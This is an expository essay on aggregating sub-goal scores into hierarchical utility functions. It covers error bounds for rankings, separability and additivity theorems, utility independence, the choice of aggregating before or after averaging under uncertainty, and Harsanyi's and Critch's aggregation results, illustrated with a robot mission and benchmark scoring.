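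*HoloCosm* (2026), a paper on estimating AI models' benchmark scores from a subset of the tests, states that two models keep their order if their errors add up to less than the gap between their scores. A small average error does not guarantee this. If nine scores are exact and a tenth is off by 0.1, the average error is 0.01, but the tenth model can still overtake one that is 0.05 ahead of it.

*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) shows that the bound is tight when score errors can take any value up to a given limit. If the gap is less than twice that limit, lowering the higher score and raising the lower one can reverse the order. The paper also points out that one often doesn't need the whole ranking. A large enough gap between places *k* and *k* + 1 is sufficient to identify the best *k* options. Under the nested mean, A and B tie at 0.70 and C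 and D tie at 0.60. If the root scores are off by at most 0.02, A and B are certain to be the top two, but the order within each pair is uncertain.

The value of *L* depends on the rule:

- **Mean:** If no input changes by more than *e*, neither does their average, so *L* = 1. The same is true of any weighted average.
- **Minimum:** If no input falls by more than *e*, the lowest cannot fall by more than *e*, and the same goes for rises. So *L* = 1 again.
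- **Product of three scores:** Change the factors one at a time. Each change moves the product by at most *e*, because the other two factors are at most 1, so the total change is at most 3*e* and *L* = 3. No smaller value works for all scores: lowering three scores of 1 to 0.99 reduces their product by 0.0297, almost three times the error.

Grabisch and colleagues give *L* = *n* for a product of *n* scores and note that the geometric mean has no finite *L*. Near 0, the geometric mean can greatly magnify a small error. For example, if one of two scores is 1 and the other rises from 0 to 0.0001, their geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.01. A threshold gate has no finite *L* either, because its score jumps at the threshold.

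The geometric mean still ranks options exactly as the product does, so it cannot be more vulnerable to reversals. It magnifies some errors, but it also widens the gaps between low scores. *L* is a convenient bound but can be much too cautious. Monotone rules allow a more precise check, because an option's root score is lowest when all its leaf scores are at their lowest possible values and highest when they are all at their highest. With *e* = 0.02, the bound for a product of three requires a gap of 0.12, but B leads A by only 0.072. Yet B's product is at least 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.78 = 0.262 and A's is at most 0.92 × 0.32 × 0.82 = 0.241, so B is certain to be ahead.

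In a deeper hierarchy, each goal's error is at most its *L* times the largest error among its sub-goals. The constants multiply along each path from the root to a leaf, and the largest product gives a bound for the root. Means and minimums have a constant of 1, so the bound stays at *e* however many levels of them there are. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of $k$-fold Aggregations* (2021) proves the same for nested maximums and minimums. Multiplying three means gives a bound of 3*e*, and multiplying three products of three sub-goals each gives 9*e*.

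This bound is useless when leaves are marked pass or fail, as in PaperBench, because a single mistake by the judge is an error of 1. In a tree of weighted averages, a better bound on the root's error is the total effective weight of the misjudged leaves. If one agent leads another by 5 percentage points, the order is right as long as the two agents' misjudged leaves together carry less than 5% of the weight.

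### Goals for which more is not better

Some quantities are best in the middle of their range. Suppose the robot's battery works best at 20°C and worse at 10°C or 30°C. If the designer uses the temperature itself as a leaf score, no monotone aggregator can represent this preference, because it must score 30°C at least as high as 20°C. Reversing the scale also fails, because the aggregator must then score 10°C at least as high as 20°C.

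The repair is to score how close the temperature *T* is to the target, for example with

*u*(temperature) = max(0, 1 − |*T* − 20|/20).

This formula gives a score of 1 at 20°C, 0.5 at 10°C and 30°C, and 0 at 0°C and 40°C. Higher scores are now better, so monotone aggregators can use the leaf and the dominance proof applies. If overheating does more harm than cold, the designer can make the score fall faster above the target. A steeper slope also magnifies measurement errors. With this formula, a thermometer that is off by 1°C changes the score by at most 0.05.

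A fixed target is not enough if the best temperature depends on what the robot is doing. Wellman and Doyle discuss the same problem with the goal of wearing a raincoat, which is desirable only in the rain. They suggest replacing it with the more fundamental goal of being dry, building the condition into the goal ("if out in the rain, wear a raincoat"), or treating it as a goal only among outcomes in which it rains. For the battery, the designer could score how close the temperature is to the best one for the current activity, so that a higher score is better in every situation.

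## What must preferences be like for a hierarchical utility to exist?

So far, the designer has chosen the leaf scores and aggregators, and these have determined the ranking of plans. A designer can instead ask scientists to rank complete missions and then look for leaf scores and monotone aggregators that reproduce their ranking, but for some rankings none exist.

Suppose a dinner guest scores four combinations of dish and wine:

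| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Fish | 0.3 | 0.9 |

No separate score for the wines lets a monotone aggregator reproduce the guest's ranking. If red scores at least as high as white, the aggregator must rank fish with red at least as high as fish with white, but the guest gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If white scores at least as high as red, it must rank meat with white at least as high as meat with red, but the guest gives them 0.4 and 1.0. No separate score for the dishes works either, because the guest prefers meat to fish with red wine and fish to meat with white.

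As with the raincoat, the difficulty comes from the choice of attributes. If the designer replaces "wine" with "the wine suits the dish", the two attributes contribute independently, and the utility is 0.3, plus 0.1 for meat, plus 0.6 for a suitable wine.

### Separable groups

A group of sub-goals is separable if its internal ranking is the same whatever happens on all other sub-goals. The group may contain just one sub-goal. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, proves that a group can have a utility of its own exactly when it is separable. Write *x* for the levels of the sub-goals in the group and *r* for the levels of the rest. The group is separable if and only if

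*u*(*x*, *r*) = *A*(*f*(*x*), *r*)

for some function *f* and some *A* that is strictly increasing in *f*(*x*).

1. Suppose the formula holds and *x* is at least as good as *y* for one value of *r*. Because *A* is strictly increasing, *f*(*x*) is at least *f*(*y*). So *x* is at least as good as *y* for every other value of *r* too.
2. Suppose instead that the group is separable. Fix the rest at any level *r*₀ and define *f*(*x*) as *u*(*x*, *r*₀). If *x* and *y* have the same *f*, they tie at *r*₀ and therefore at every *r*, so *u* depends on the group only through *f*. If *x* has a higher *f*, it is better at *r*₀ and therefore at every *r*, so *A* is strictly increasing.

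Step 2 also lets the designer find the science score by fixing the return score at any convenient level and asking the scientists to rank combinations of mapping and sampling. The resulting score is only ordinal, so the designer could square it and have the root's aggregator take the square root. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, consider this lack of uniqueness a major drawback of the general form because it makes the utility function harder to construct.

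In a tree, the leaves under each composite goal must form a separable group, and so must each leaf by itself. Checking each leaf alone is not enough. In Bergstrom's example, a commuter prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of gasoline, but prefers the bicycle when she has none. She may never be worse off with more of any of the three, yet "vehicles" is not a separable group. A designer could fix the hierarchy by putting gasoline under the same composite goal as the car and the bicycle.

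These conditions apply to strictly increasing aggregators. If an aggregator is only monotone, like the minimum, the group's ranking may have ties for some values of *r*, but it must never reverse as *r* varies. With finitely many options, this weaker condition is also sufficient, because we can rank *x* above *y* if *x* is better for at least one *r*, and the absence of reversals makes this ranking consistent. The wine preferences fail even this condition.

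### A test for smooth utilities

If utility is smooth and increases with every sub-goal, the designer can check separability with derivatives. The marginal rate of substitution between sub-goals *i* and *j* is the ratio of their partial derivatives. It measures how much of *j* makes up for a small loss on *i*. The pair is separable from a third sub-goal *k* when this rate does not depend on *k*:

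∂/∂*xₖ* [(∂*u*/∂*xᵢ*) / (∂*u*/∂*xⱼ*)] = 0

For a larger group, the condition must hold for every pair of sub-goals inside the group and every sub-goal outside it. The test is named after Wassily Leontief and Masazo Sono, who independently introduced separability in the 1940s, according to *Separability* (Frondel and Schmidt, 2008).

Suppose the robot's science score is the geometric mean of mapping *m* and sampling *s*, and the root averages science with return *r*:

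*u* = (√(*ms*) + *r*)/2

The rate between mapping and sampling is *s*/*m*, which does not involve *r*, so science is separable. The rate between mapping and return is ½√(*s*/*m*), which does involve *s*, so mapping and return do not form a separable group. Suppose one plan scores 0.64 on mapping and 0.5 on return, and another scores 0.36 and 0.65. If both score 1 on sampling, the first plan has the higher utility, 0.65 against 0.625. If both score 0.25 on sampling, the second does, 0.475 against 0.45. The designer therefore could not regroup the tree to put mapping and return under one goal.

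The test does not work for pass-or-fail leaves, which have no derivatives. For a single leaf there is no pair to compare, so the designer only needs to check that raising its score never makes the outcome worse.

### When the utility is a sum

The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics describes separability as much weaker than additivity. For the utility to be a sum, every group of sub-goals has to be separable, including groups that cut across the hierarchy. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, that this is also enough under certain conditions. Preferences must be continuous, each sub-goal must vary over a continuum of levels, every combination of levels must count as an outcome, and at least three sub-goals must matter, in the sense that changing one alone can make an outcome better or worse. Then the preferences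 have a utility of the form

*u*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = *v*₁(*x*₁) + … + *vₙ*(*xₙ*)

if and only if every group is separable.

One direction is easy to prove. When two outcomes differ only within a group, the terms for everything else cancel and so cannot affect the comparison. The converse is harder, and Bergstrom omits its proof from his notes as too elaborate.

The theorem covers more rules than the weighted sum because it concerns only the ranking. For example, the product of positive scores ranks options the same way as the sum of their logarithms. The robot's utility above, which has a geometric mean inside an ordinary mean, is not additive in this sense because mapping and return are not separable from sampling.

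An additive utility also makes the leaf scores cardinal. The designer can multiply all the *vᵢ* by the same positive number and add a constant to each, but any other change would alter the ranking.

With two sub-goals, checking every group reveals too little, because the only groups are the two single sub-goals and the whole. Bergstrom gives the example

*u* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂²

For non-negative amounts, *u* increases with both *x*₁ and *x*₂, so each is separable. But (1, 1) and (3, 0) tie at 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) tie at 17. If the utility were additive, we would have

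*v*₁(1) + *v*₂(1) = *v*₁(3) + *v*₂(0)

*v*₁(3) + *v*₂(2) = *v*₁(8) + *v*₂(1)

Adding the two equations and cancelling gives *v*₁(1) + *v*₂(2) = *v*₁(8) + *v*₂(0), so (1, 2) and (8, 0) should also tie, but their utilities are 7 and 8. With two sub-goals, preferences must therefore also pass this test, called double cancellation, for all choices of levels.

Every combination must count as an outcome, even an infeasible one, because the requirement concerns preferences. Abdellaoui and Gonzales note that a car buyer's preferences have to cover combinations of engine, brand and price that no manufacturer sells. The robot's designer would likewise need preferences about a complete map made without photographs, even though such a map may be hard to imagine. The theorem does not apply to trees with pass-or-fail leaves, such as PaperBench's, because those leaves have only two levels.

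### Why shared sub-goals force a sum

Ten sub-goals form more than a thousand groups, too many to check for separability one by one. In 1968, the economist W. M. Gorman showed that checking a few overlapping groups can be enough, because their separability implies that of others. Two groups overlap if they share at least one sub-goal and neither contains the other. If two overlapping groups are separable, so are their union, their intersection, the part of each outside the other, and those two outside parts combined. The theorem needs conditions like Debreu's: preferences must be continuous, every combination of levels must be included, and each part must matter whatever the levels of the others.

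Call the three parts *P*, *Q* and *R*, with *Q* the shared part. Gorman's theorem makes each part separable and each pair of parts separable. Debreu's theorem then applies to the three parts, so they combine additively:

*f*(*P*, *Q*, *R*) = *a*(*P*) + *b*(*Q*) + *c*(*R*)

In a tree, two composite goals either have no leaves in common or one goal's leaves include all of the other's. The tree can therefore use a minimum at one node and a product at another. The choice of aggregation functions is restricted when a sub-goal has two parents.

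Suppose the robot's map depends on coverage *c* and photographs *p*, and its sampling depends on *p* and soil cores *s*. The designer scores the map as *cp* and sampling as *ps* and adds them, so the total is *p*(*c* + *s*). Every aggregator is monotone, but neither composite goal is separable. With no soil cores, scoring 0.9 on coverage and 0.3 on photographs gives a higher total than scoring 0.5 on both (0.27 against 0.25). With a soil-core score of 1, it gives a lower total (0.57 against 0.75). The first option still has the higher map score, so a team that planned the mapping by this score alone would choose wrongly.

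If the designer wants map and sampling scores that people can use separately, coverage (*c*), photographs (*p*) and soil cores (*s*) have to combine additively. Even then, adding the two scores can mislead because it counts photographs twice. If the map score is *c* + *p* and the sampling score is *p* + *s*, their total is *c* + 2*p* + *s*. With soil cores fixed, the total ranks mapping options by *c* + 2*p*, while the map score ranks them by *c* + *p*.

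*Notes on separable preferences* (1984) shows with counterexamples that Gorman's result does not extend to groups that satisfy only the weaker condition for monotone aggregators. The minimum of three scores is a simple counterexample. No group's ranking reverses when the other scores change, but no sum can represent the minimum. The scores (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) tie, so a sum would have to give 0.9 and 0.3 the same value on the first sub-goal. But (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) beats (0.3, 0.9, 0.9), so those values would also have to differ. *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities* confirms that if overlapping groups are separable in this weak sense, that implies nothing about whether their unions or differences are.

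### Preferences over gambles

When an agent also ranks gambles, a sub-goal needs a property stronger than separability to have its own utility. A group is utility independent if the agent's ranking of gambles over the group does not depend on the levels at which the other sub-goals are fixed. A guaranteed outcome is a gamble with only one possible result, so every utility-independent group is also separable.

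In *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, Keeney (1976) derives the form utility must then take. The argument is easiest to follow with two sub-goals, each utility independent of the other. Let the worst outcome have utility 0 and the best have utility 1. Let *a*(*x*₁) be the utility of reaching *x*₁ on sub-goal 1 with sub-goal 2 at its worst, and let *b*(*x*₂) be the utility of reaching *x*₂ on sub-goal 2 with sub-goal 1 at its worst.

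1. The agent ranks gambles on sub-goal 1 in the same way at every level of sub-goal 2. Changing *x*₂ can therefore only multiply the utility of sub-goal 1 by a positive number and add a constant: *u* = *b*(*x*₂) + *c*(*x*₂)*a*(*x*₁).
2. By the same reasoning for sub-goal 2, *u* = *a*(*x*₁) + *d*(*x*₁)*b*(*x*₂).
3. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives (*c*(*x*₂) − 1)/*b*(*x*₂) = (*d*(*x*₁) − 1)/*a*(*x*₁), wherever *a* and *b* are not 0. The left side depends only on *x*₂ and the right side only on *x*₁, so both must equal a constant, *k*.
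4. Therefore *c*(*x*₂) = 1 + *kb*(*x*₂), and *u* = *a* + *b* + *kab*.

Now rescale *a* and *b* to run from 0 to 1 by writing *a* = *k*₁*u*₁ and *b* = *k*₂*u*₂. Here *k*₁ is the utility of complete success on sub-goal 1 and none on sub-goal 2, and *k*₂ is the reverse. The result is

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *kk*₁*k*₂*u*₁*u*₂

Complete success on both has utility 1, so *k* = (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)/(*k*₁*k*₂). The form is called multiplicative because, when *k* is not 0, it is equivalent to

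1 + *ku* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kk*₂*u*₂)

Suppose science alone is worth *k*₁ = 0.5 to the robot's designer and a safe return alone is worth *k*₂ = 0.3. Then *k* = 0.2/0.15 = 1.33, and

*u* = 0.5*u*₁ + 0.3*u*₂ + 0.2*u*₁*u*₂

The positive *k* means that the sub-goals are complements, so success on both is worth 0.2 more than the sum of the two separate successes. The designer therefore prefers them to succeed or fail together. An even chance of complete success or complete failure has an expected utility of 0.5, compared with only 0.4 for an even chance of science alone or return alone, although each sub-goal succeeds with probability one half in both gambles.

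If *k*₁ and *k*₂ were 0.7 and 0.6, *k* would be −0.71, and the sub-goals would be partial substitutes. The all-or-nothing gamble would still be worth 0.5, but the gamble that always achieves exactly one sub-goal would be worth 0.65. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ add up to 1, *k* is 0, the utility is a weighted sum, and the designer is indifferent between the two gambles.

Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example with health and wealth. Having both is worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. Each is utility independent of the other, because the agent always prefers a higher chance of health and a higher chance of wealth. But the agent also cares whether they occur together. The expected utility is 2 if all four combinations are equally likely, and 2.5 if there is an even chance of both or neither. Dividing the utilities by 5 gives *k*₁ =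 0.4, *k*₂ = 0.2 and *k* = 5, so health and wealth are strong complements.

Only choices between gambles reveal this interaction. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative form turns it into a sum, so an agent with a non-zero *k* can rank certain outcomes exactly as an additive agent does. A utility is additive over gambles when the agent cares only about the probabilities for each sub-goal separately, not about correlations between sub-goals. Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum from a different condition.

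With three or more sub-goals, the multiplicative or additive form requires every group of sub-goals to be utility independent. Then 1 + *ku* is the product of the factors 1 + *kkᵢuᵢ*, with the same *k* throughout. If only the individual sub-goals are utility independent, the utility is multilinear, so every group may have its own interaction constant. Ten sub-goals can then require about a thousand constants, compared with ten for the multiplicative form.

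### Composition trees

Wellman and Doyle (1992) argue in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* that giving a group of sub-goals its own utility function amounts to claiming that the group is utility independent. If a designer writes several such functions, the claims together can determine the shape of the hierarchy.

Their example is a plan for moving cargo, with seven attributes: bulk cargo moved, expenses, lateness, vehicles, facilities, crews and safety. The planner has separate utility functions for:

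- bulk cargo
- safety
- expenses and lateness
- expenses, vehicles, facilities and crews
- vehicles and facilities

The two groups that contain expenses overlap. Keeney proved a version of Gorman's theorem for gambles, which implies that expenses, lateness, and the group of vehicles, facilities and crews are each utility independent. The planner had not written a function for any of these three.

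The resulting tree has three branches at the root: bulk cargo, safety and a composite of the other five attributes. The composite uses a multiplicative aggregator to combine expenses, lateness and resources. Resources combine crews with a joint score for vehicles and facilities. The planner cannot split this score, because nothing in the list implies that vehicles or facilities are utility independent. Crews have no utility of their own either, so the best number of crews may depend on the vehicles and facilities available.

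Bernhard von Stengel developed the general theory in *Decomposition of multiattribute expected-utility functions* (1988). He calls a group of attributes "autonomous" if it satisfies a looser version of utility independence that also allows preferences to reverse or collapse into indifference. A composition tree records all the autonomous groups of a utility function. Each node is a group, and its children are the smaller groups that make it up. At a node with an additive or multiplicative aggregator, any combination of its children is also autonomous. At a multilinear node that does not reduce to either form, only the individual children and the whole node are autonomous. The tree is unique, and von Stengel notes that it often matches a natural hierarchy of the attributes, so a designer can compare it with the hierarchy they have drawn up. If "science" does not appear as a node or as a combination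 of one node's children, the preferences do not support a separate science score.

### Do an agent's goals decompose?

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, have disagreed about whether advanced AI systems would have additive goals. One contributor argued that more intelligent systems compress what they represent, and that the simplest goals to represent are those an agent can evaluate by adding up the value of each part, ignoring interactions between parts. An AI with such a goal might fill the universe with copies of whatever small pattern it valued. The contributor acknowledged that arguments about which goals are simple are speculative. Debreu's theorem gives another reason for caution, because additivity requires every group of parts to be separable, and a single interaction like the one between dish and wine rules out additivity.

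The contributor also suggested that risk aversion might stop goals from decomposing across possible worlds. A commenter replied that it does not. If world *i* has probability *pᵢ* and contains an amount *xᵢ* of something valuable, an expected-utility maximiser with utility *x*ᵃ values the gamble at

*p*₁*x*₁ᵃ + *p*₂*x*₂ᵃ + …

This is a sum over worlds whether the agent is risk-neutral (*a* = 1) or risk-averse (*a* = ½). In some alternatives to expected utility, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, attitudes to risk can prevent an option's value from being such a sum.

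The reply is correct about possible worlds, but a designer who adds up sub-goal scores needs utility to be a sum over the parts of a single world, and risk aversion can make that impossible. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the number of sub-goals it achieves, out of two. An even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 0.71, while an even chance of the first alone or the second alone has an expected utility of 1. Each sub-goal has the same probability of success in both gambles, so an additive agent would be indifferent. In Keeney's form, after scaling the best outcome to 1, this agent has *k* = −0.83. It ranks sure outcomes by the number of sub-goals achieved, but no sum of separate sub-goal utilities can represent its preferences over gambles.

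## Does the ranking survive uncertainty?

When a plan's results are uncertain, the agent has to average over possible outcomes as well as combine sub-goals. Part of the dominance guarantee still holds. If plan *y* scores at least as well as plan *x* on every leaf in every possible outcome, then any monotone aggregator gives *y* at least as high a score in each outcome, so *y*'s expected score is at least as high too.

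Often, though, the designer knows only that one plan has a higher expected score on every leaf, which does not guarantee that it has a higher expected utility for the composite goal. Suppose a steady plan guarantees the robot 0.4 on both mapping and sampling. Under a riskier plan, the weather determines which instrument works, so the robot scores either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), each with probability one half. The risky plan has the higher expected score on each leaf, 0.5, but its minimum is 0.1 in either weather, so an agent that maximises the expected minimum chooses the steady plan. An agent that maximises the expected product makes the same choice, because the product is 0.16 for the steady plan and 0.09 for the risky one. Both rules therefore prefer the plan with lower expected leaf scores, even though they respect dominance when outcomes are certain.

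If the agent averages each leaf's score before aggregating, the risky plan's inputs are (0.5, 0.5), and both rules choose it.

| Rule | Risky plan: aggregate, then average | Risky plan: average, then aggregate | Steady plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Geometric mean | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

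A weighted sum gives the same result whether averaging over possible outcomes comes before or after aggregation, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For a product of two scores, the two results differ by the scores' covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, so the order doesn't matter if the scores are uncorrelated. The minimum and the geometric mean penalise uneven scores, and averaging first evens them out, so aggregating first never gives a higher result with either of them, and never gives a lower one with the maximum.

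### Aggregate first or average first?

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has names for the two orders. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its return is the total reward from one run. With several objectives, the return is a vector *G* with one entry per objective, and scalarisation converts this vector into a single number with an aggregator *A*.

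- **Expected scalarised return (ESR)** is E[*A*(*G*)]: aggregate each run, then average.
- **Scalarised expected return (SER)** is *A*(E[*G*]): average each objective, then aggregate.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows how the choice between SER and ESR can reverse a decision. One action yields rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the other yields (1, 1) for certain. The aggregator multiplies the two rewards. Ignoring a discount factor that affects both actions alike, SER multiplies the expected rewards, so the gamble scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the certain action scores 1. ESR takes the expected product, so the gamble scores 0 and the certain action still scores 1.

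The survey recommends SER when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and ESR when the policy will run only a few times or each run serves a different person. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about their own outcome, not the average outcome across patients.

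The ranking depends on whether good results in one run can make up for bad results in another. Suppose the designer averages the results of several independent robots into one mapping score and one sampling score, and values the mission at the lower of the two. With one robot, the risky plan has an expected value of 0.1. With two it has 0.3, because there is an even chance that one robot maps well and the other samples well. With four it has 0.35, and with ten it exceeds the steady plan's 0.4. As the number of robots grows, the value approaches 0.5, the SER result. A designer with a small fleet can therefore apply ESR to the pooled scores instead of assuming that good and bad results will fully balance.

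Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve several timescales. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances each day for a month. Harm rises most steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. On the most toxic task, the most experienced worker receives about 17.5 a day, which is below 25 but adds up to 525 over 30 days. The other two would receive about 28 and 56 in a single day. Keeping the experienced worker on that task all month therefore exceeds the monthly level, and rotating the workers exceeds the daily one. A designer who applies the utility function only to single days, or only to whole months, misses one of these harms.

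The order also matters when the designer replaces the average with another measure of risk, as *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) points out. Suppose the designer cares about the worst case, and success on either mapping or sampling is enough, so the aggregator is the maximum. Aggregating first gives the risky plan 0.9, since one of the two always succeeds. Taking the worst case of each leaf first gives it 0.1, although no possible outcome has that value.

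### Harsanyi's theorem

With the minimum, each order has a cost. ESR can reject a plan that has a higher expected score on every leaf. SER can rank a gamble above every outcome it could produce: it gives the risky plan 0.5, although both possible outcomes have a minimum of 0.1. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that implies only a weighted sum avoids both problems. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with people in a society. With sub-goals in place of people, the theorem has three premises:

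- **Leaf scores:** for each leaf, a gamble is better when its expected score is higher.
- **Expected utility:** the agent ranks gambles over whole outcomes by the expected value of some utility function *U*.
- **Dominance over gambles:** a gamble with at least as high an expected score on every leaf is at least as good overall, and better if its expected score is higher on some leaf.

It follows that *U* = *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *aₙxₙ* + *b*, where every *aᵢ* is positive. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an argument that needs little mathematics. For two sub-goals with scores from 0 to 1, the argument begins by setting *U*(0, 0) = 0 and *U*(1, 1) = 1.

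1. Compare two fair coin flips. One gives (*x*, *y*) or (0, 0), and the other gives (*x*, 0) or (0, *y*). Both have expected scores of *x*/2 and *y*/2, so dominance makes them equally good. Their expected utilities are therefore equal, which gives *U*(*x*, *y*) = *U*(*x*, 0) + *U*(0, *y*).
2. Compare (*x*, 0) for certain with a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability *x* and (0, 0) otherwise. The expected scores are again the same, so *U*(*x*, 0) = *x* · *U*(1, 0). By the same reasoning, *U*(0, *y*) = *y* · *U*(0, 1).
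3. Write *w* for *U*(1, 0) and *v* for *U*(0, 1). Then *U*(*x*, *y*) = *wx* + *vy*. Both weights are positive, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each better than (0, 0).

With more sub-goals, step 1 can separate them one at a time.

The argument assumes that the agent can combine any score on one leaf with any score on another. Harsanyi left this assumption unstated, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note. Later proofs, including one by Coulhon and Mongin (1989), don't need it, but several sets of weights may then fit. For example, if every plan that maps well also samples equally well, choices between plans can't show how much mapping and sampling each contribute. The theorem also doesn't specify which weights the designer should use. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, need further axioms to determine them.

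*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that has to combine many people's preferences, and warns that any rule other than a weighted sum of their utilities can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. A similar risk may arise when combining sub-goals, depending on whether the theorem's premises hold for them.

### Do the premises hold for sub-goals?

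Dominance over gambles is harder to justify for sub-goals than for people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say it expresses ethical individualism, the idea that what is good overall depends only on what is good for each individual. But sub-goals have no interests of their own, and a designer may care how they turn out together, as with the truck that must be both loaded and fuelled. Step 1 rules out such interactions, so accepting it means setting the constant *k* to 0 in the form that Keeney derived.

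The theorem is therefore a weak argument for adding up sub-goal scores. Even when the theorem is applied to people, some philosophers and economists accept dominance when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles.

The premise about leaf scores fails if the scores measure something other than utility under risk. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem need not measure how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism without a further premise linking utility to well-being. For the robot, a mapping score of 0.4 might mean that it maps 40% of the site. The designer may prefer a guaranteed 40% to an even chance of 90% or 10%, even though the gamble averages 50%.

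If the utility of each score is its square root, the risky and steady plans tie on both leaves, since (√0.9 + √0.1)/2 = √0.4. With a more cautious utility, such as the logarithm, the steady plan is better on each leaf, so dominance no longer favours the risky one. The theorem then requires a sum of the transformed scores, not of the areas.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected on grounds of fairness to ranking gambles by expected utility. He considered a good that only one of two people can have and that is worth 1 to each. Harsanyi's sum assigns the same value to giving it to the first person, giving it to the second, and tossing a coin for it. Diamond argued that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance. But expected utility cannot rank a gamble above two equally good outcomes, because the gamble's value is their average.

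Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society should be at least as rational as its members, and he doubted that random choices had any value for fairness. The philosopher John Broome replied by describing the outcomes more fully. Receiving the good after a fair draw is then a different outcome from receiving it by favouritism, and the fair one can have a higher utility. This keeps the preference for a fair draw consistent with expected utility, but a sum of individual utilities can include the difference only if being treated fairly is part of each person's own good. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, also defends evaluating final outcomes first and averaging afterwards. His criterion takes the expected value of the "equal-equivalent", the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. This is an ESR rule, and unlike Harsanyi's sum of utilities,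 it can penalise inequality within each outcome.

The fairness objection matters when the sub-goals stand for people, for example two research teams that both want the robot for the day. It is weak for most goal hierarchies, because sub-goals such as mapping and sampling are not owed fair treatment.

### Weights that shift with the evidence

Harsanyi's theorem applies the same probabilities to every sub-goal. But an agent may have parts that make their own forecasts, such as a mapping module and a sampling module with different weather forecasts. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that if two parties agree on at least one comparison but have different utility functions and different probabilities, no single utility function and set of probabilities can respect every preference they share.

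Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what a machine acting for both parties should do instead. He assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

1. If the machine can choose between policies at random at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂] for some weights. Here E₁ and E₂ are expectations under each party's own beliefs.
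2. Split both expectations according to what the machine might observe. The contribution of an observation *o* is *w*₁*P*₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)E₂[*U*₂ | *o*].
3. After observing *o*, the machine should therefore act as if the weights were *w*₁*P*₁(*o*) and *w*₂*P*₂(*o*).

The party that gave the observation a higher probability gains weight. If both always give the same probabilities, the factors cancel and Harsanyi's fixed weights remain.

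In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. The robot starts with equal weights on their utilities. If it sees red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. If it sees green, Bob gets the cake. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from this policy. A robot with fixed equal weights would always split the cake, which gives each of them 20, and Critch proves that no other fixed weights can match the policy for both of them.

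The main objection is that Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because their beliefs conflict. If the true probability of red is *q*, their expected utilities are 30*q* and 30(1 − *q*), which add up to 30. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20, so whatever *q* is, at least one of them would be better off splitting it. Economists call this spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) links it to the difficulty of respecting everyone's preferences when beliefs differ.

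Critch acknowledges that it seems odd to reward accurate predictions with more influence over goals, but argues that the parties would otherwise pass up a policy that both prefer. He also lists gaps in the proposal. The theorem does not set the starting weights, parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs, and they may have private information worth trading. The last gap is especially relevant to modules inside one agent. If they can share their data, the designer can have them agree on a forecast, which leaves no reason for the weights to shift.

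### Geometric averaging

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of LessWrong posts, recommends a family of methods that tend to maximise a geometric expectation, which is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. An even chance of 0.9 or 0.1 has a geometric expectation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. One of the methods is Nash bargaining, in which parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their utilities.

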